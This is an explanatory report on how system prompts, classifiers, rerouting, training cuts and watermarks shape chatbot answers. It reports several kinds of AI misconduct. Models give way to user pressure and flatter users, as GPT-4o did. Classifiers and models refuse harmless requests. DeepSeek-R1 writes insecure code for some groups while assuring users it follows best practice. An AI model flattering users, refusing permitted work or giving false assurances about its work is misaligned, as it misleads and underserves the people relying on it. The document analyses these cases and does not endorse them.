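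The wording of a system prompt can matter a great deal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 12 system prompts on 500 questions that a model could answer correctly, and then disputed its answers. The model normally gave way 22.6% of the time. This rose to 38.6% with the selected prompt, which began "You yield to social pressure" and told the model to adopt the other person's suggestion. Its first answers were as accurate as before, at about 56% on the full set of questions. Another prompt, which called the model "extremely sycophantic" and told it always to agree, added only 0.8 points. The 16-point effect comes from a prompt picked out of 12, so an ordinary prompt would probably have a smaller effect.

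A prompt can also reduce agreement with the user. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an instruction to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven showed the opposite fault more often, being cold or paternalistic towards the user.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated two effects that a simple count of refusals mixes together. A prompt might help a model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it might just make the model readier to refuse everything. The researchers wrote 72 prompts, some of which stressed answering and others refusing or asking for clarification, and tried them on 13 models. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, *F* the share of safe ones it refuses, and *z* the function that converts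 a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means a model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. The average *c* was 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. If *d*′ stays at about 2.4, near the study's average, this change raises refusals from roughly 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more readily, but did not reliably help them distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones.

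The choice of model affected the answers more than the system prompt did. On a measure of explained variation from 0 to 1, the choice of model scored 0.94 for willingness to refuse, and the type of prompt scored 0.29. For discrimination, the scores were 0.91 and 0.08. These results come mainly from open-weight models, which received 850 requests under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. A small Llama model classified the answers. A human checked 105 of the GPT, Claude and Gemini answers and agreed with the final labels on 69%.

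Other tests found little or no change in the answers. *PersistBench* (2026), which measures how models misuse stored memories, swapped a ChatGPT-style prompt for Gemini- and Claude-style ones and found no systematic effect. This check used only 50 examples, so it could have missed a moderate effect. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, describes gains in performance as uneven. A prompt that targets a particular behaviour can shift it by several points or more, but swapping one general-purpose prompt for another may have little effect that a small test can detect.

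### Prompts as quick patches

Companies also use system prompts to suppress behaviour that began in training. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours.

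Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the change. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, initially blamed the original system message. OpenAI later said the "vibe" line was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

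OpenAI traced the problem to training instead. It had begun to reward answers partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that the combination of this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company credits the prompt edit with reducing "much of the negative impact" but gives no measurements. It began withdrawing the model the next day, so outsiders had little time to study the patched version.

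xAI used a similar remedy in July 2025, when Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Its official system prompt contained no instruction to do so, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for those of its maker. On 15 July the company added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". Someone who saw only that line might assume that an earlier instruction had caused the problem.

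In the 2026 instructions for its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning such creatures to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with its own playful system prompt. In training, the reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

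Responses written with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response, on average, as other responses. The habit also spread to responses written without the prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it, although OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt was present. Training on the model's own outputs then probably reinforced the habit.

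OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added the Codex instruction. It also published a command that removes the instruction for people who want the goblin references back.

The Codex prompt as a whole may have had odd side effects. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which several GPT models had to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mostly or always answered "good" either way. Ten runs is a small sample, but GPT-5.5's complete reversal is unlikely to be chance. The Codex prompt contains many instructions besides the line about creatures, so the test can't show whether that line caused the change.

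A system prompt can change what a chatbot does as well as how it words its answers. ChatGPT's study mode, introduced in July 2025, uses system instructions that tell the model to guide students with questions and hints rather than do their homework for them. The same model can therefore solve an equation in one chat and decline to in another. But a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a behavior it suppresses in one product can appear in any other product that lacks the instruction. Removing the behavior from the model takes more training or a different model, which is why OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o even after editing its prompt.

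### Instructions added during a conversation

Models often have trouble following complex instructions in long conversations, so a provider can insert new instructions close to the user's latest message. For example, Anthropic added a "long-conversation reminder" to lengthy chats with Claude in 2025.

OpenAI's Codex has a more recent version of this technique. In April 2026, OpenAI added a command that lets a user set a goal, and the agent then works until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison found that the feature relies mainly on two prompts, one for continuing the work and one for the budget, which the software automatically adds at the end of a turn.

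Insertions of this kind can change a chatbot's behaviour partway through a conversation, even though the user has changed nothing and the opening system prompt is the same. They would not show up in a prompt extracted from a new chat, or in an experiment that asks each question in a fresh conversation.

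## When does a safety system refuse, soften or reroute an answer?

A safety system can stop an answer, leave out parts of it, or pass the request to another model. This goes further than inserting an instruction halfway through a conversation, which leaves the same model to write the answer. Providers use four main methods, often in combination, and some are much easier for users to notice than others.

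### Four ways to hold back an answer

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. A hospital's IT manager and a criminal could both ask a chatbot how ransomware gets into a hospital's network, and nothing in the question would show which of them was asking. Safety researchers call such requests dual-use.

The simplest mechanism is to train the model to refuse. In post-training, the developer rewards the model for helping with requests the safety policy allows and for declining those it forbids. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, so a small change in the wording of a request can turn an answer into a refusal. The user sees that the model has declined, sometimes with a reason.

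OpenAI argues in the GPT-5 system card that training a model either to answer fully or to refuse works poorly for dual-use questions, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. For GPT-5 it introduced safe completion, a training method that judges the content of the answer rather than the user's presumed intent. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within the policy's limits. It might explain that ransomware often arrives in a deceptive email and describe how hospitals protect themselves, but leave out working code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning model gave safer answers, had less severe failures and was much more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained with the refusal approach. The user may not realise that an answer is partial unless the model mentions the omission.

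The third mechanism, the safety classifier, works outside the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company built one for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Staff wrote rules that separate permitted from restricted content, used the rules to produce training examples, and trained a smaller model on those examples. When the classifier blocks something, the user sees either a notice instead of an answer or an answer that breaks off.

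Some systems check in two stages to save computing power. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 examines the model's internal computations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check.

The fourth mechanism is rerouting, in which another model answers. The user gets a reply, perhaps a complete one, and may or may not be told of the switch. For Fable 5, Anthropic's app switches models automatically and names the one that answered. Its API blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal, but developers can choose to have another model answer instead. People using a developer's product therefore depend on that developer to pass this information on.

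### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose it checks a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 messages correctly and 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995 by mistake. Although it classifies 99.5% of all messages correctly, 84% of its flags are mistaken.

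In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

share of flags that are mistaken = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

The share of flags that are mistaken grows as the harm gets rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking, and 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These categories add up to at most 900 messages in a million, close to the 1,000 in the example. If the same classifier looked only for psychosis and mania, about 98% of its flags would be mistaken. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives because avoiding them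 would mean missing too many people in danger.

A second check can greatly reduce the share of flags that are mistaken. If it keeps 95% of the 950 correct flags and clears 90% of the 4,995 mistaken ones, about 900 correct and 500 mistaken flags remain, and the mistaken share falls to 36%. But the system also misses nearly 50 more harmful messages.

A harmless message is still unlikely to set off an alarm. In the example, the chance is one in 200. Over a conversation of 20 harmless messages, the chance of at least one alarm is about 10%, if each message carries the same independent risk. In practice, alarms cluster around certain subjects, so a virologist may run into them every day, while a poet may almost never do so.

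Some false alarms are also deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but it also blocks the ordinary questions that fall inside it.

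### How often models refuse harmless requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The company wrote harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages, and counted how many each model refused. A second test used harmful requests and counted the answers that gave no harmful help. Anthropic ran both tests through the API without a system prompt and again under the conditions of its consumer app, claude.ai.

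| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, app | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% | 97.71% | 98.29% |

All three models refused more in the app. Fable 5 went from declining one harmless request in 10,000 to about one in 200, while its safe handling of harmful requests rose by 1.6 percentage points. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses. A refusal rate measured through the API may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the app.

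These rates are low, but Anthropic chose the requests and graded the answers, and each test was a single message. The test also counts only refusals, so it probably leaves out requests that a classifier wrongly flags and a weaker model then answers. Fable 5 can therefore refuse almost nothing in this test and still send many harmless requests to another model.

Rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on which harmless requests the testers choose. Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, for example, found a rate of roughly 4% to 7%, many times Anthropic's figures. Requests near the border between safe and unsafe are the hardest to treat consistently. ALICE, a firm that tested Opus 4.8 for Anthropic with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, found that the safeguards blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

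### ChatGPT's emotional messages, September 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing "acute distress" to a different model. On 27 September, an X user published evidence that ChatGPT was already rerouting messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The evidence came from technical data sent with the answers, which named the model behind each one. ChatGPT showed no on-screen notice of the switch. Users also identified a second hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to receive requests for something possibly illegal, according to The Decoder.

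A day later, a user called Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which the tester had named Nexus, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the router sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to the safety model. It also rerouted an affectionate remark with no hint of distress and a question about the chatbot's own persona.

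This is good evidence that harmless messages could trigger the switch, but it doesn't show how often they did. The 48 exchanges come from one tester's chats with an invented persona, and Lex was clearly angry with OpenAI. The two "distil" messages also came at different points in the conversation, so the friendly wording may not be the only difference between them.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system worked message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". "Sensitive and emotional topics" is much broader than "acute distress", and disclosure on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

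OpenAI had serious reasons to introduce safety routing in ChatGPT. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reports that some ChatGPT models had endorsed users' delusions instead of redirecting the conversation. The company also faced a wrongful-death lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reports allegations, including that the chatbot offered help with a suicide note.

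Some evidence suggests that rerouting could help. In October, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on severe mental health problems, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Each comparison used between 507 and 677 answers. Moving someone in crisis from GPT-4o to this model would probably have improved the answers they received.

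But the update came after the September complaints. In an automated test of hard mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. The benefit of rerouting a message in September therefore depended on which model received it, and OpenAI's figures don't cover gpt-5-chat-safety. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers.

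Paying users objected that they had chosen one model and received another. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off, and quotes one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Others found the routing patronising, or felt that OpenAI was applying protections meant for children to adults. Lex added that OpenAI was in effect treating every rerouted user as a potential crisis case.

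Some of these users objected to the routing itself, and others to its secrecy. OpenAI could have addressed the secrecy and kept the protection by showing a small label with the name of the model. A notice that the system has detected distress might embarrass or alienate a person who is already struggling. That is a fair argument against announcing the reason for the switch, but a much weaker one against naming the model.

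OpenAI soon changed where it sent messages that showed signs of acute distress. Its router had been sending them to slower reasoning models, according to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its practices in October. When the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, such messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which responds faster. Users whom OpenAI judged to be under 18 would get a more restricted version of ChatGPT. The summary does not mention an on-screen notice for rerouted messages. It also predates the GPT-6 models, so ChatGPT's present routing may differ.

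### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic made the same kind of switch visible when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had previously given models of this class only to selected organisations. In its launch announcement, the company listed three kinds of request Fable 5 would hand to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). It promised to tell users every time, and put the share of sessions with a switch at under 5% on average.

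How much a user loses in a downgrade depends on the request. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5, run without its safeguards, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into complete working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A professional testing a company's defences could therefore lose a great deal when switched to Opus 4.8, while a schoolchild asking a biology question may notice no difference. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch. The question soon got a normal answer again.

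The broad classifiers made misuse harder. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that tried to get Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under that model's usual safeguards and on 5% with Fable 5. Many of these tasks were simple and could have legitimate uses, so a failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean that serious harm was prevented.

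Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and later loosened its safeguards in another field. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

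Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 while the company refined the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, an update on 7 August cut the number of biology questions switched to another model by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model (Claude Opus 5 as of the update). Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

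Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, describes a notice that announces the switch and a label that names the model that answered. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged message pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose another model. Users learn much more from these notices than they did from ChatGPT in September 2025. But the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back, whereas OpenAI said its own lasted for a single message.

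The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and uploaded files, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a switch. To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer appears. Anthropic says it chose these categories because they had the lowest false-alarm rates among its classifiers as of September 2026, but its help page gives no figures.

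### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with a fourth restriction, on work on the most advanced language models, such as the infrastructure for training them or the design of specialised chips. This restriction worked very differently from the others. Fable 5 itself would answer, but less effectively than it could, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

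Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model reads it; using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a form of extra training that takes little compute and adjusts a small number of parameters. With all three, the user gets a fluent answer with no obvious sign of interference.

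The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that faster AI development was itself a risk, and that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. A technical safeguard would enforce that rule against "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Anthropic's plan to covertly limit Claude Fable 5's capabilities appeared on page 13 of a public 319-page document, and critics found it within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and saw it as support for the view that safety is an excuse for monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes a former Anthropic researcher who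 feared that scientists applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic maintained that the restriction was narrow and would not affect most AI research.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic backed down. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company would now visibly reroute requests of this kind to an Opus model, as it did with cybersecurity requests. According to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company also told developers how to report a mistaken flag, in a statement posted by ClaudeDevs.

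Hiding such a measure seems too harmful in a tool that people rely on for work, and a visible switch withholds the same help. A hidden measure may waste a determined rival's time, whereas a rival who sees a block can adjust the request or use another model. But it also wastes the time of anyone flagged by mistake, and the arithmetic above suggests that mistaken flags can easily outnumber correct ones. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer might build on it, blame their own method, or publish an unfairly low score for the model. They would also have no reason to use the appeal form.

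The 0.03% figure is Anthropic's estimate of how often the safeguard would act, and it doesn't measure how much worse the answers were. The episode shows that a leading provider built a system to quietly weaken answers and announced it in a document few users would read. We can't conclude from this that other providers do the same, since answers can also get worse because of a bug or an attempt to save money.

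### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Answers can also get worse without any safeguard acting on the request. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of the model rather than DeepSeek's app or API, which rules out hidden prompts and outside classifiers as the cause.

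For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks, on subjects such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt. The plainest version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the others added a customer or place irrelevant to the task. Each model attempted every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. A language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Checked against a human's scores for 85 of the answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

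With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

That one comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibetan one led to 68 vulnerable programs and the plain one to about 48. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in 100. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the plain one, so some gaps this large could arise by chance. The pattern across versions is better evidence. Mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), the Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, and chance is less likely to explain the same result for three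 related subjects.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with an account management page but no real check on who could open that page. Every repetition had severe flaws, while a site for a football fan club had much milder ones. In another case, involving payments for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 produced insecure, invalid code along with an assurance that it followed "PayPal's best practices". A customer who believed that assurance would be worse off than one who got a refusal.

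R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. Because the researchers queried the model directly, with no other software in between, these refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike suggests that the code got worse as an accidental result of training, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, and have seen it when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

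The cause may not be political. R1 may have learned from less, or worse, code connected with Tibet or the Uyghurs, or an unusual phrase in the prompt may make its code worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that even an irrelevant date in a system prompt can change a model's accuracy. The refusals make a political cause more plausible, since they show that R1 treats at least one of these groups as a special case, but they don't show that the same training produced the insecure code. CrowdStrike admits that it lacks the information to settle the matter, which would probably require DeepSeek's training data.

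OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed earlier results from CrowdStrike as an incident involving indirect harm. The experiment can't establish such harm, because CrowdStrike wrote the prompts itself and its tests don't show that any Tibetan or Uyghur organisation ever used such code. DeepSeek has also released newer models since R1, which dates from January 2025.

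### Kimi K3.1 Pro and an announced gap

In October 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. It disclosed the removal when it introduced the model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

On Moonshot AI's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far more capable at hacking than the previous model, K3, which solved 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training,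 which improved its coding in general. Skill at finding and fixing software faults probably carries over to exploiting them.

Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, and its own classifiers would not protect copies that other people run, so it had a practical reason to act during training.

Users of K3.1 Pro see no notice that an answer about security might have been better, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But Moonshot publicly disclosed the gap and its size, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can measure it again. The gap also doesn't depend on who is asking. There is no detector that could flag a user by mistake, but the missing training affects a hospital's security team as much as the criminals trying to break in.

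## Does a watermark change the text a user reads?

A text watermark is added when software turns a model's probabilities into words, and it leaves the trained model unchanged, whereas Moonshot changed what its model had learned. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would mark all their text in this way to comply with European Union law. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that some subscribers cancelled and that a tool promising to remove the watermark gained more than 10,000 GitHub stars within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

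Some critics object to watermarking on principle. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls it "unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice an iota of clarity" to hide clues about a text's origin. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that its method has no practical effect on quality or content. Whether a watermark reduces clarity depends on how it steers word choice, which varies greatly among published methods.

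### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed one of the first watermarking schemes for chatbots. Before each token is generated, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the score of every green token. The split changes with the preceding token, so no word is always green.

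The scores are the raw numbers from which the model's probabilities come. Adding *δ* to a token's score multiplies its weight by *e*^*δ*, after which the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) sets out. If a token has probability *p* and every other candidate is red, its new probability is

*p*′ = *pe*^*δ* / (*pe*^*δ* + 1 − *p*).

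With *δ* = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4. A green token with probability 0.40 rises to 0.83, while one at 0.01 rises only to about 0.07. These are the largest possible increases, because the formula assumes that every other token is red. If green tokens together hold half the probability, the first token rises to 0.70 and the second to just under 0.02, and every red token falls to about a quarter of its original probability.

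The rule has the most effect where the model gives several words similar probabilities. A red token with a probability of 0.999 is still chosen more than 99% of the time. But small risks add up in text that has to be exact. A computer program might contain 100 tokens with that probability, half of them red. If the rare alternatives are evenly split between the lists, the chance that the model departs from the expected token at least once is 10% without the watermark and about 21% with it.

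In their review of the literature, Nemecek and colleagues describe earlier research on code in which fewer programs passed their tests when a green-list watermark acted on every token. Applying the watermark only where the model had a real choice of token recovered most of the loss.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It repeats the split for each token in a passage and counts how many are green. If *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *T* the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, then

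*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

When half the vocabulary is green, a person writing without the key should use about 100 green tokens in 200. If the detector counts 130, *z* = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed by chance about three times in 100,000.

### Watermarks that keep the odds

A green list raises the probability of some words at the expense of others. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's November 2022 description of a method that avoids this. The software keeps the model's probabilities but, instead of picking words at random, picks them using numbers that look random but come from a secret key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows pi can later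 recognise the sequence of moves.

In Aaronson's scheme, often called the Gumbel method, the key and the preceding text determine a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The software picks the token with the highest value of *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. In the earlier painkiller example, the model gave paracetamol a probability of 0.6, ibuprofen 0.3 and aspirin 0.1. If their values of *u* are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the results are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31, 0.8^(1/0.3) = 0.48 and 0.7^(1/0.1) = 0.03, so the software prints *ibuprofen*. A different key could produce another name, but over all possible keys the software picks each drug with exactly the probability the model gave it.

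The detector recomputes *u* for each token and adds up −ln(1 − *u*). Here ibuprofen contributes 1.61. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text averages more because tokens with a high *u* are more likely to be chosen.

Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, uses a tournament instead. In a one-round version, the software draws two candidate words according to the model's probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each word a score, called a g-value, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. It then picks the word with the higher g-value, or picks at random if they tie.

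Suppose ibuprofen has a g-value of 1 and the others have 0. Ibuprofen then wins whenever the software draws it at least once, with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Paracetamol wins if the software draws it twice (0.36) or draws it with aspirin and it wins the toss (0.06), which makes 0.42. Aspirin gets the remaining 0.07. A second key, just as likely as the first, reverses all three g-values:

| Drug | Model's probability | Only ibuprofen has g = 1 | Only ibuprofen has g = 0 | Average of the two keys |
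|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Ibuprofen | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Aspirin | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Every pattern of g-values has a mirror image like this, so each token's average probability over all keys is exactly what the model computed. Adding rounds with fresh g-values gives the key more influence over which token is chosen and makes the watermark easier to detect. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, which gives a stronger signal but doesn't preserve the average probabilities.

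OpenAI's watermarking method, textGrain, dates from October 2026 and limits how much the key can influence the choice of words. Its first author, Xiang Li, gives an example in 樊's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without the watermark, the model is equally likely to write that the weather is warm or cold. Half the keys make "warm" 70% likely and the other half make it 30% likely, so the average across all keys remains 50%.

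Entropy measures how much choice is left. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so fixing the key in Li's example reduces the entropy by about 12%. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), textGrain limits this loss to a set fraction of the original entropy. The Gumbel method removes all of the entropy, because the key fully determines the next token.

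### What "unchanged" covers

Providers say that such watermarks leave the text unchanged. For a single token, this means that its average probability over all the keys the provider might have chosen is the same as without the watermark. But a provider doesn't choose a new key for every word. Under the first key in the table, ibuprofen has a probability of 0.51 after the words "The usual choice is", and it will have that probability whenever the same context recurs.

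The blogger Sean Goedecke defends Anthropic's watermark with the example of a model that chooses "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%. He argues that the watermark doesn't change how often "grey" appears. This is true when averaged over many contexts, because the key makes "grey" more likely in some and "overcast" more likely in others, but it may not hold for a particular phrase under a particular key.

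The guarantee can extend to a whole answer, so that someone who receives one answer, marked with a randomly chosen key, is as likely to get any given text as without the watermark. If the same few words come up twice in an answer, the key produces the same numbers both times, and the answer may start to repeat itself. To preserve the guarantee, the software has to leave the second occurrence unmarked or use new random numbers for it.

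The guarantee doesn't cover multiple answers generated with the same key, which become more alike. Without a watermark, the two friends who asked about painkillers would read the same drug name with probability 0.46. A one-round tournament with a shared key raises this to 0.51, averaged over the eight possible patterns of g-values. With the Gumbel method, if the words before the drug name were the same, the probability would be 1, and anyone who regenerated the answer would also get that name.

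Anthropic's watermark uses the key and "a few words that come before", so the key can steer two people's responses in the same direction even if their conversations differ. This hardly matters when the choice is between "overcast" and "grey", but it matters more to someone who asks for 20 company names, or to a researcher who samples a model repeatedly to see how varied its opinions are.

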